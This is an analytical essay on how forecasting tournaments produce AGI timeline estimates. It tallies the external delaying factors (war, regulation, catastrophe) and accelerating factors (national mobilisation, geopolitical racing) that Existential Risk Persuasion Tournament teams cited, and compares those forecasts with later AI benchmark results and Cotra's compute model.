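# Delaying and accelerating factors in forecasters' written reasons about AGI timelines

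## How forecasting groups produce AGI dates and written reasons

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it and no precedent, so estimates of when it will arrive rest largely on judgement. Several organisations collect these judgements by putting precisely worded questions to groups of people, who answer with probabilities or years. The organisations often ask for written reasons too. Some of the questions are instead about transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some groups treat a year of world economic growth above 15% as the sign that it has arrived.

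A forecast's rationale is the written reasoning behind it. Forecasters may discuss the technology itself (chips, algorithms, data) or external factors, which are events or policies outside technical AI research that change when AGI arrives. A war that destroys chip factories would be a delaying factor, and a government crash programme would be an accelerating one.

### Tournaments, teams and panels

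In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions with probabilities, and the organisers score the answers against what happens. The best-known series ran from 2011 to 2015. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to find the best ways to get forecasts from crowds and combine them. The questions had answers that anyone could check, such as who would take office as president of Russia in 2012. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers.

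The organisers scored them with the Brier score. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, give it for a yes-or-no question as

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gave 60% to an event that then happened scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it fails to happen, the score is 0.36. Lower is better.

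At the end of each year, the Good Judgment Project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. Mellers and colleagues report that these forecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions, year after year. Had their scores been due to luck, they should have fallen back towards the average the following year. A company, Good Judgment Inc, now also certifies a small number of participants in its open tournaments as superforecasters.

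That record comes from questions that stayed open for weeks or months. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute (a research group that runs tournaments and surveys), warns that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI or to long-range questions. Nobody can yet calculate a Brier score for a forecast about 2050, so Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly split skilled forecasters into separate teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median forecast. Teams get feedback within days, but the score measures agreement with other skilled forecasters, and Karger and colleagues concede that two teams may converge because they share a misconception.

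A forecasting team, such as Samotsvety, is smaller than a tournament. A handful of people, often with good tournament records, pool their probabilities and answer questions for clients or the public. For an expert panel, organisers recruit specialists and question the same people repeatedly, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, suggests that repetition may help to separate real changes of mind from noise, which a one-off survey cannot do. Panels and tournaments overlap in practice, because organisers like to include both superforecasters and specialists.

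### Why the groups ask for reasons

It is hard to tell from a score why a forecaster did well. The economist Ezra Karger and colleagues point out that someone can be right for the wrong reasons, or wrong about an event and still right about the forces behind it. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger says that a policymaker finds it very hard to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and much easier to rely on analysts who can name the mechanisms at work. Reasons matter even more for AGI dates, because an outsider may have to wait a long time for the outcome and has little else to examine until then.

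Reasons also carry some information about accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues took 55,463 rationales from the IARPA tournaments and had language models rate each one for sixty patterns of reasoning, among them the use of past frequencies and the over-simplifying of a complex situation. The combined rating correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast and at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. Human raters did worse on the same material, and they leaned heavily on length: the square root of the word count correlated at 0.62 with their average rating, although length had almost no relation to whether a forecast was accurate. A rationale that lists six possible interruptions to AI progress may look more careful than one that lists a single interruption. On this evidence the list itself is no reason to trust the date more. (These were geopolitical questions, and nobody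 can yet run the same test on AGI dates.)

Forecasters' written reasons also leave out some of their thinking. The IARPA tournaments encouraged rationales but did not require them. The forecasting company FutureSearch says in its essay *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* that nearly all tournaments have thirty or more questions, so most people can't spend ten hours on any one of them. Teams such as Samotsvety give justifications to their clients, but privately. FutureSearch has an interest in this complaint because it sells forecasts that come with reasons, but its point about time is hard to dispute.

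### How an outside event enters a date

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by a certain year if nothing interrupts progress. A large war would cut that chance to 10%, and the forecaster puts the chance of such a war at 20%. There are then two possible worlds, and the forecast is the average of the two, each weighted by how likely it is:

0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 10% = 32% + 2% = 34%

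The possibility of war lowers the forecaster's probability by six points. If the probability rises by two points a year around that time, it will reach 40% about three years later than it would have with no risk of war. When a group publishes a single "AGI date", that is usually the year in which the probability reaches 50%, and delaying factors push it back in the same way.

The forecaster also sees a 20% chance of an accelerating event, a national AI programme on a wartime scale, which would raise the chance of AGI by that year to 70%. For simplicity, the example assumes that the war and the programme never happen together.

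| World | Chance of this world | Chance of AGI by the year in that world | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither event | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| War | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| National programme | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| All worlds together | 100% | | 40% |

The forecast returns to 40%, where it stood before the forecaster considered either event. Someone who never thought about war or governments would publish the same number, so readers can only learn from the written rationale whether the forecaster weighed them. A forecaster who counts the wars but leaves out the crash programmes will end up at 34%, with a later date than the forecaster's own beliefs support.

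The simplifying assumption also leaves out the possibility that a war might cause the programme. In the same interview, Karger describes a study in which people worried about AI said that a war between major powers would change their view of the risk a great deal. He thinks they may expect war to speed up investment in AI, and he mentions the possibility of a "Manhattan Project–style effort". If half of all such wars set off an effort like this and left the chance of AGI at 50%, and the other half left it at 10%, the average chance given a war would be 30%. The first sum would then rise from 34% to 38%, removing most of the delay without any change in the forecaster's probability of war.

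### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

The 40%, 10% and 70% are conditional forecasts, each made on the assumption that some event does or does not occur. The 34% is an unconditional forecast, meant to include every interruption and boost that might occur, weighted by its likelihood. In the simple sum, war is the only one included. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on method, describes building a single forecast this way, from different possible worlds, what would happen in each and how likely each is.

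Karger and colleagues draw such sums as trees. One of their illustrative trees gives a 50% chance that AI systems do well on a programming test by 2030. The chance of a year of world growth above 15% by 2045 is 45% if they do and 10% if they don't. Weighting each branch by its probability and adding the results gives an unconditional forecast of 27.5%, which differs from the forecast for either branch.

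Two groups with the same views about AI can therefore publish different AGI forecasts, one giving the 40% figure and the other the 34%. A careful group states its condition, such as no war or pause in development. Often forecasters state no condition, and readers have to treat the forecast as unconditional even though the forecaster may have assumed that nothing much would go wrong.

The gap between a pair of conditional forecasts can show how much a forecaster expects an event to affect when AGI arrives. Ought's *Conditional series*, a set of paired questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, uses such pairs partly to check consistency. But the gap doesn't always reflect cause and effect. For example, rapid AI progress could make rival states more likely to fight. AGI would then come sooner in scenarios with a war, even if the war did nothing to speed it up.

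An unconditional forecast can also include a factor that the written reasons leave out, partly because forecasters lack time and partly because they work from trends. Twenty years of computing data already include a financial crisis and a pandemic, so a forecaster who extends that trend may see no need to mention either. The text can also discuss a factor that has no visible effect on the number. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland estimates the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars will provide. He considers a permissive regulatory climate that would make his number too low, and an accident followed by a regulatory backlash that would make it too high. His medians, 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, are what doubling the late-2024 share of 0.27% every year would give. The percentages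 alone therefore don't show whether regulation affected his forecast. But Mayland does say that regulation is part of why he is less optimistic than other forecasters, which suggests that it kept him from going above the trend.

### The factors and the counting rule

Forecasters cite a few kinds of external factors in their written reasons about AGI timelines. Each event is classified by whether the forecaster says it would delay or accelerate AGI.

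| Direction | Factor | What belongs under it |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying | War | Fighting that cuts off chips, destroys facilities or draws people and money away. A Taiwan conflict (a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from) belongs here |
| Delaying | Regulation or deliberate slowdown | Laws, treaties, limits on trade in chips, or a pause that developers choose |
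| Delaying | Economic downturn | A recession, financial crisis or collapse in investment that reduces spending on AI |
| Delaying | Public backlash | Hostility among voters, workers or customers that slows the building or use of AI |
| Delaying | Other catastrophe | A pandemic, natural disaster or major accident, including one that AI causes |
| Accelerating | National mobilization | A state directs money, people and industry into AI as it would in wartime |
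| Accelerating | Crisis-driven investment | A war, pandemic or other shock pushes money into AI |
| Accelerating | Geopolitical racing | Rival states hurry AI along for fear that the other will get there first |
| Separate | Ordinary commercial competition | Companies spend in order to beat other companies |

Commercial competition is not counted as an accelerating factor because it is already part of the trend that most forecasters extend. Counting it would make nearly any discussion of AI companies look like a discussion of outside shocks. It is sometimes hard to separate from geopolitical racing, since governments and companies talk about the same race. A rationale counts as geopolitical racing if it gives rivalry between states as the reason for the speed.

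One event can count as two factors. A team that expects a war to wreck chip supply and also prompt a state programme has named both war and national mobilization. Public anger that leads to a new law counts as both backlash and regulation if the team names both. If a team says its forecast holds "unless there is a war over Taiwan", war counts as a reason for a later date. A vague condition such as "barring major disruption" doesn't count because it names no factor.

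A mention means that one team or group named one factor at least once on one question. A team that brings up war in four sentences of the same rationale adds one mention, while bringing it up on two questions adds two. A group that publishes one joint text counts as one team, so a tournament with many teams can produce far more mentions than a pair of authors. It therefore makes more sense to compare delaying with accelerating mentions within a group than to compare totals between groups.

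The number of times forecasters mention a factor does not show how much it changes their forecasts. In the first sum above, war took off six points because a 20% probability was multiplied by a gap of 30 points. A war with a 2% chance and the same gap would take off only 0.6 points but would still count as one mention. Karger and colleagues make a similar contrast between two possible events in Asia, each of which would also count once. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would drastically change anyone's estimate of nuclear extinction, but they put its chance below one in 100,000. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are far more likely but would barely change the estimate.

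The other large limit is that most readers, and anyone tallying the reasons, see summaries. Karger puts the written explanations from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament at more than five million words, and warns that the published account of its arguments is "filtered through the researchers and the research assistants" who condensed the material. According to Hadshar, the material had already been filtered once, because each team wrote up the main arguments from its own discussions and the summary drew on those write-ups, with selected quotations. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, with 1.7 million words of rationales. Forecasters sometimes object to the summaries. Good Judgment, whose own reputation was at stake, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that a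 Forecasting Research Institute blog post about one of the panel's surveys left out nuance that the full report contained.

When a summary quotes three teams on war, other teams may have written the same thing without being quoted. The counts are therefore minimums, and a factor with no mentions may still appear in the unpublished text.

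## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament on when AGI arrives

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. It covered threats to humanity as a whole, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and included a few questions about when AGI or something close to it would arrive. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants were superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to existential risk. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, and reports when they expected AGI and the arguments they gave.

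### How the tournament worked

Forecasters moved through four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of the value of research when technology also brings new dangers, they first submitted forecasts individually and then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members of the merged teams debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts.

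The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For questions that can't resolve for decades, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards agreement with other skilled forecasters. They also gave prizes for rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. These incentives may have affected which reasons people wrote down. A forecaster who privately expected a government crash programme, but thought nobody else did, would gain little under reciprocal scoring by forecasting an earlier date, and would gain from writing the idea down only if it persuaded other people.

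Hadshar's list of arguments identifies the teams only by number, from 336 to 344. Each team's rationale summarises the reasons different members gave for different forecasts, so it isn't a joint position. A sentence about war, for example, may record the view of one member whom the rest of the team ignored.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither the superforecasters nor the experts had materially changed the other group's views. The researchers think participants were probably looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where embarrassing feedback was less of a threat. If so, some of the written reasons are justifications for dates that participants had already settled on.

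Over the tournament, the standard deviation of superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while that of AI experts' dates rose by 35%. On a second AGI question, the standard deviation fell by 42% among superforecasters and tripled among AI experts. Only nine AI experts answered the first question and five the second, so one person's change of mind could account for much of the increase among AI experts.

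### The forecasts and what they were forecasts of

Question 44 asked when the first "advanced AI" would exist and be publicly known. The organisers required a single system that could do four things:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it
- answer questions well across diverse fields
- solve interview-level programming problems from a benchmark called APPS
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less

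Question 51 asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that AGI exists. The organisers also surveyed participants after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world equally profoundly. It defined transformative AI by whether world growth exceeds 15% in a year.

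| Forecast (group medians) | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, year | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI, 90% interval | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Survey: AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
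| Survey: transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |

The "all experts" column includes specialists in nuclear weapons, biology and general existential risk. At most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts answered the advanced AI question, so the date forecasts come from far fewer people than the tournament's 169 participants.

The wording of the question made a very large difference. Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' Bostrom figures for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42% for 2070, while superforecasters in the survey gave AGI a 13% chance by that year. Some of that gap may come from who answered, because 78 superforecasters completed the survey and only about 30 had forecast Bostrom's verdict. The survey also had no prizes or teamwork. But Hadshar finds that forecasters generally gave later dates when asked about AGI directly than when asked indirectly. The superforecasters seem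 to have considered the four tests a much lower bar than AGI, since their median date for passing the tests was 2060 and their survey answers put AGI well beyond 2070.

Some of the answers contradict one another. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Their median probability for a year of 15% growth was 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, even though any such year before 2070 would also fall before 2100. A war or recession that shifted AGI by three or four years would be hard to detect in answers this inconsistent.

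Even so, the superforecasters gave later dates than other forecasters of the time. When the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the crowd on Metaculus expected a weaker version of AGI in 2028 and a stronger one in 2040. The superforecasters expected the tournament's advanced AI, which falls between the two in difficulty, in 2060.

### The organisers' list of outside events

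Hadshar sorts the arguments into those for shorter and those for longer timelines, with a heading for external factors in each. There are five external factors on the longer side: wars, intentional slowdowns, a catastrophe with some other cause, economic downturns, and attacks on AI systems. The shorter side has one, which is that wars may lead to AI arms races. (The possibility that quantum computing speeds things up also appears there, but that is a technical development.)

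The list's five-to-one split looks like a strong tilt towards delay. Its footnotes quote the teams and give the team and question number, so readers can check how much text supports each heading. The table below covers only the two questions about AGI dates. "None" means that the footnotes quote the team on that question but not on any external factor, and a dash means that they don't quote the team on that question.

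| Team | Advanced AI (question 44) | Bostrom affirms AGI (question 51) |
|---|---|---|
| 336 | None | None |
| 337 | None | None |
| 338 | Delay: catastrophe | – |
| 339 | – | Delay: war. Acceleration: geopolitical racing |
| 340 | – | None |
| 341 | None | None |
| 342 | – | – |
| 343 | Delay: catastrophe | Delay: catastrophe |
| 344 | Delay: deliberate slowdown | Delay: catastrophe |

That makes six delaying mentions and one accelerating mention. Four of the six concern catastrophe. Without those four, two delaying mentions (one of war and one of slowdown) and one accelerating mention remain, too few to show which way forecasters lean.

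The headings for war as a delaying factor and as an accelerating factor cite the same footnote, which quotes one sentence from team 339 about the Bostrom question. The team suggests that wars "might have erupted halting progress", but adds that the same reasoning could support faster development through an arms race. It gives no probability for such a war and doesn't say which effect would be larger. On this evidence, the tournament's forecasters didn't treat war as a delaying factor, because the only team quoted was undecided about whether war would slow or speed up development.

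Fighting comes up once more, in team 341's list of ways an AGI might be vulnerable, which includes "war or sabotage" against a system housed in a server farm. But the team wrote the list for questions 3 and 4, which were about the risk of an AI catastrophe, so it isn't evidence about the dates anyone gave.

**Deliberate slowdown.** Team 344 cites the possibility that people will intentionally slow progress as a reason for advanced AI to come later, but doesn't say who would slow it or how. In the other quotation under this heading, team 336 writes of "possible legislation or pushback against AI" if people come to fear that it threatens humanity. This is the only passage in the list that mentions either a law or public hostility. It comes from question 45, on the largest amount of computing that anyone would use to train an AI system, and the team was explaining why that amount might be smaller.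 A smaller training run could well mean a later AGI, but the team doesn't draw that conclusion in the quoted passage. The quotation belongs with the rationales for the tournament's questions on computing costs and spending.

**Catastrophe.** Team 338 explains why some forecasters gave "never" as the upper end of their range for advanced AI. Forecasters had to name a year by which they were 95% confident that the system would exist. Anyone who puts the chance of human extinction before that point above 5% can't name one, because the probability never gets as high as 95%. In symbols:

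chance of advanced AI by a given year = (1 − e) × F

Here e is the chance that extinction comes first, and F is the chance of advanced AI by that year if extinction doesn't happen. If e is 6%, team 338's catastrophe changes the upper end of the forecast range to "never" but only slightly delays the median, which is the date that people quote. For the overall chance to reach 50%, F has to reach 50% ÷ 0.94, or about 53%. The superforecasters' Bostrom figures rise by roughly one percentage point a year between 2050 and 2100, so the extra three points take about three years.

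Team 344, by contrast, brings up catastrophe while arguing for short timelines. It says that the likeliest way for Bostrom not to have affirmed AGI by 2050 or later is a disaster, unrelated to AI, that sets humanity back by years or decades. According to Hadshar, this was part of an argument for forecasts of 55% by 2030 and 100% by both 2050 and 2100, compared with superforecaster medians of 1%, 20.5% and 74.8%. The forecasts of 100% make no allowance for such a disaster. In a tally, this counts as a delaying mention even though it accompanied some of the shortest timelines in the tournament.

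Team 343 says that an existential catastrophe might halt science. It adds that an AGI could change the world so radically, perhaps by causing human extinction, that nobody could run the four tests. The question would then never resolve, even though AGI had arrived.

**Economic downturn.** The footnote for this heading contains a single quotation, again from team 343: "Perhaps X-Risks, slow scientific progress, or the unknown theoretical impossibilities" might make AGI, or Bostrom's being convinced of it, very unlikely. ("X-risks" are existential risks.) The sentence doesn't mention a recession, a financial crisis or a fall in investment. It is also quoted under catastrophe and under unforeseen technical blockers, where it fits much better. The most likely explanation is a copying error, and the footnote may well have been meant to quote a team that wrote about recessions. Hadshar flags two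 other quotations, both from team 341, that were tagged as arguments for lower forecasts but supported higher ones. Unless such a passage about recessions is found, economic downturn has no mentions on the date questions.

**Attacks on AI systems.** Team 341's argument is by far the most developed of the five. The team argues from evolutionary theory and the history of computer security that attackers will slow and at times reverse AGI development. It expects attacks from nation states, criminals, protesters and cryptocurrency miners who want computing power, and it thinks AGI systems may attack one another. It describes war, sabotage and how attackers could poison the enormous quantities of data that AGI systems learn from. It adds that a system spread over many machines might be slow to notice an intrusion and repair itself. But all of this comes from questions 3 and 4, and the footnotes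 don't show that it changed anyone's forecast of when AGI arrives.

Two passages come close to naming an outside event. Team 344 refers to "events that could interrupt human progress", which is too vague to count. Team 338 wonders whether researchers will choose to work on the tested skills, given funding and academic fashion. The team is discussing which problems researchers find attractive, not an outside event such as a downturn that could cut funding.

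The quotations on AGI dates also contain little about accelerating factors. The only external one is an arms race, which Team 339 mentions to qualify a point about delay. Nobody describes a state programme on a wartime scale or a crisis that pushes money into AI.

### How much room technical reasons took

By the same counting rule, these footnotes contain 16 mentions of technical reasons for a later date on the two AGI questions, compared with six mentions of external reasons.

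| Technical reason for a later date | Teams on advanced AI | Teams on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models won't be enough, so AGI needs new breakthroughs | 338, 344 | 336, 340 |
| Unforeseen blockers | 343, 344 | 343 |
| One system has to be good at many tasks | 336, 338, 341, 343 | – |
| The last part of the problem is the hardest | 337, 343 | 343 |
| Too little training data | – | 340, 341 |

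Team 343 compares AGI to driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem took about 10% of the work. The same team warns that earlier machine learning methods advanced quickly until they reached their limits, and that a forecaster who extends the trend during the fast phase can't tell when progress will slow. Team 341 points out that most problems will have no training data, because people haven't digitised most human behaviour. Team 336 disputes the claim that generalising is hard, citing Gato, a DeepMind model that had already shown that one system could handle diverse tasks.

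A few reasons concern the question's wording more than AI. Team 336 doubts that any company will build a system with exactly the four skills in question 44, so they may not appear together until a much more capable system has them as a by-product. Even then, showing that it can play *Montezuma's Revenge* may not be anyone's priority. Team 338 similarly says that researchers may choose another game. Such reasons push the forecast back without implying that AI progress will be slow.

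According to Team 341, its members disagreed about advanced AI because they extrapolated from different periods. Those with short timelines projected from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while the others looked at some 75 years of work on AI, during which many optimistic predictions had failed. Neither argument depends on a war or a law changing the pace of AI development.

Views about outside events would also have to be implausibly strong to explain the gap between the two groups. The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance of Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050, and the experts gave 45.5%. If both groups agreed about the technology, the experts ignored interruptions, and any interruption would rule out AGI by 2050, the superforecasters would need to have put the chance of an interruption at about 55% (45.5% × 0.45 ≈ 20.5%). Nothing in the quotations suggests that they thought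 a derailing war, ban or disaster was more likely than not. Their doubts about the technology probably account for most of the difference.

The organisers probably quoted more from arguments that teams developed at length, so the 16-to-six ratio is better evidence of what forecasters thought worth explaining than of everything they considered.

### How accurate the forecasters were by 2025

By mid-2025, enough of the tournament's short-run questions had resolved for the organisers to check the forecasts' accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the total as 172, and says that the resolved ones dealt with AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The researchers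 compared superforecasters and experts with each other, with a sample of educated members of the public, and with two simple algorithms, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than the public. The gap between the best and worst groups of tournament participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters did not beat either algorithm. The participants' combined median forecasts were much more accurate than individual ones, but did not beat trend extrapolation.

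On AI, both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters were further off.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
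| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold level at the Olympiad in July 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a similar result from a separate contest on AI benchmarks, which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins. Machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, but superforecasters kept guessing too low.

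The tournament's forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, so their scepticism didn't extend to technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The forecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it turned out to be.

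We can learn very little about the delaying factors from the Olympiad forecast. Suppose a superforecaster thought AI had an even chance of gold by 2025 if nothing interrupted progress. For wars, bans or recessions alone to lower that to 2.3%, the forecaster would have had to think an interruption about 95% likely. None of the quoted forecasters came close to that view. With a more ordinary 20% chance of interruption, the forecast for an uninterrupted world would have been 2.9%, almost as wrong as the published one. The error therefore lay in how fast the superforecasters thought the technology would improve. This weakens the technical arguments that took up most of their rationales, but only partly, because a system can win gold in mathematics and still lack the general ability that the AGI questions were about.

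Three years without a war over Taiwan or a ban on AI training isn't much evidence either. A forecaster who gave such an event a 20% chance over several decades would have thought it very unlikely in the first three years. The success of trend extrapolation is weak evidence for a similar reason. An algorithm that doesn't allow for shocks will do well in a period without large ones, and the organisers attributed its performance partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities and about unlikely events that didn't happen.

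We also can't yet use forecasters' accuracy to tell whose long-run views to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and participants' beliefs about long-term risks. The first deadline for the Bostrom question is 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by then, and AI experts gave 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have been wrong about the date, but their reasons for expecting a war, a slowdown or a recession to delay AGI will still be untested unless one of those events has happened.

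## The same tournament on computing costs and spending

Forecasters in the XPT also predicted how much AI developers would pay for computing. Their written reasons on this subject include a national AI project, which never comes up in the quoted rationales on AGI dates. Three questions matter most:

- Question 46: how much anyone would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050
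- Question 47: the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing power, on a widely used processor, by the same years
- Question 48: how far training efficiency would improve by 2024 and 2030, measured against AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) uses the answers to work out inputs for a well-known model of AI timelines. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published the model in 2020.

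### How a spending forecast becomes a date

Cotra's model gives the probability that, by a certain year, someone could afford the computing needed to train transformative AI. It starts with the amount of computing this training would have required with 2020 methods. Nobody knows this amount, so Cotra used biology to estimate a very wide range. One estimate is based on the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, and another on all the computation performed over the course of evolution.

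The requirement falls every year as algorithms improve. Meanwhile chips get cheaper and developers' budgets grow. Training becomes affordable when

money available × computing per dollar ≥ computing required

An outside event can therefore change the date by changing how much computing each dollar buys or how much money is spent. A war that destroys chip factories reduces the computing per dollar, while a recession reduces spending and a state programme increases it. Since these two terms multiply, a budget ten times larger makes up for chips that cost ten times as much.

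Developers may be able to afford the computing before they have the system. Cotra warns that the model's probability will therefore be too high in the first few years, because developers may still lack data or have to comply with regulations. For 10 to 50 years ahead, she is willing to treat the probability as a rough estimate of when transformative AI arrives.

### Reasons for expensive chips and small budgets

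Two teams brought up Taiwan when they discussed chip prices. Team 336 says that a war, "especially over Taiwan", could raise prices or slow improvement. Team 339 says that in an unstable world, tensions over Taiwan could stop prices from falling, because the US might need decades to bring chip manufacturing home. This counts as a mention of war, although Team 339 doesn't use the word, because the danger it has in mind is losing access to Taiwan's chips.

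Team 339 was undecided about war's effect on AGI dates, but in discussing chip prices it mentioned only war's delaying effect. Question 47 didn't cover how many chips governments might buy.

Team 336 adds that a global economic decline could slow technical advances. Team 343 says a catastrophe could halt or reverse the fall in prices, and team 337 imagines one so severe that people go back to mechanical calculators or pen and paper. Team 337 puts the chance of such catastrophes at around 5%, so it says they should affect only the 95th percentile of its forecast. Teams rarely say how far an outside event should change a number, and this case suggests that a team can discuss a disaster at length without changing its median.

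Hadshar lists ten arguments for higher chip prices. Only three of them (war, economic decline and catastrophe) are external factors, and most of the others are technical, such as physical limits on how small transistors can get. Team 337 reports that five of its eight forecasters relied on an outdated Wikipedia article, so they predicted future prices higher than those buyers could already get.

Team 336 writes that "the days of 'easy money' may be over" and points to cost-cutting at Meta and Google. This reason falls under economic downturn. Some members of team 340 suspected that researchers had been showing off with large models and that companies would soon come to their senses. That is a judgement about whether large models are worth the money, though a generous reader might count it as a collapse in investment.

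The other arguments for low spending had little to do with outside events:

- Team 337 thought the cost of the largest training runs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years.
- Team 341 noted that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, cost only $4.6 million. An earlier trend would have required a run costing at least $200 million by 2021, and $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, which was more than any company's budget.
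- Teams 336, 340 and 341 expected a shortage of training data to keep models small.
- Teams 336, 337 and 343 expected cheaper computing and better algorithms to hold costs down.

Team 341 was right that the old trend couldn't continue, but the forecasters gave too little weight to the possibility that it would slow greatly and still be fast. Team 338 said the lower estimates, including its own median, came from multiplying the cost of current projects by a modest factor.

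On question 45, about the size of training runs, Team 336 mentioned legislation and pushback, which adds one mention of regulation and one of public backlash. None of the arguments quoted on question 48 involves an external factor.

### A national project and a race with China

Both accelerating mentions come from Team 337. The team says very high spending would make sense if a great public project or an international collaboration took on AI research. It compares this to the Manhattan Project and to two peaceful collaborations, the Large Hadron Collider and the ITER fusion reactor. "The probability of such a collaboration eventually appearing is not small," the team writes. Its other scenario is competition between the United States and China over AI capabilities.

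Two teams also expect AI itself to raise the limit on spending. One forecaster in team 337 gave "astronomical numbers" because AI might cause an economic explosion, and team 344 describes experiments run by AI as "beyond valuation". Such growth would result from advanced AI rather than from an external factor, but it could shorten the time between a fairly capable system and AGI.

Team 336 mentions strong commercial competition between rich players who want to sell AI products. Team 343 makes the related point that developers will spend more as AI earns more.

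The table compares these mentions with those on the two AGI-date questions. Team numbers are in brackets.

| Factor | AGI dates (questions 44 and 51) | Costs and spending (questions 45 to 48) |
|---|---|---|
| War | 1 (339) | 2 (336, 339) |
| Regulation or deliberate slowdown | 1 (344) | 1 (336) |
| Economic downturn | 0 | 2 (336 twice) |
| Public backlash | 0 | 1 (336) |
| Other catastrophe | 4 (338, 343 twice, 344) | 2 (337, 343) |
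| **All delaying factors** | **6** | **8** |
| National mobilization | 0 | 1 (337) |
| Crisis-driven investment | 0 | 0 |
| Geopolitical racing | 1 (339) | 1 (337) |
| **All accelerating factors** | **1** | **2** |
| Commercial competition (separate) | 0 | 1 (336) |

National mobilization appears only in the right-hand column. Geopolitical racing appears in both, but only team 337 treats it as a separate reason. A question about money probably makes people think about who could pay, and governments are an obvious answer.

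Delaying mentions outnumber accelerating ones by eight to two, but these counts are very small. Both accelerating mentions come from one short passage by one team, and team 336 made five of the eight delaying mentions.

### What the forecasts do to the model

The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Cotra had expected $1 billion by 2025. Their forecasts for later years also differed.

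| | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
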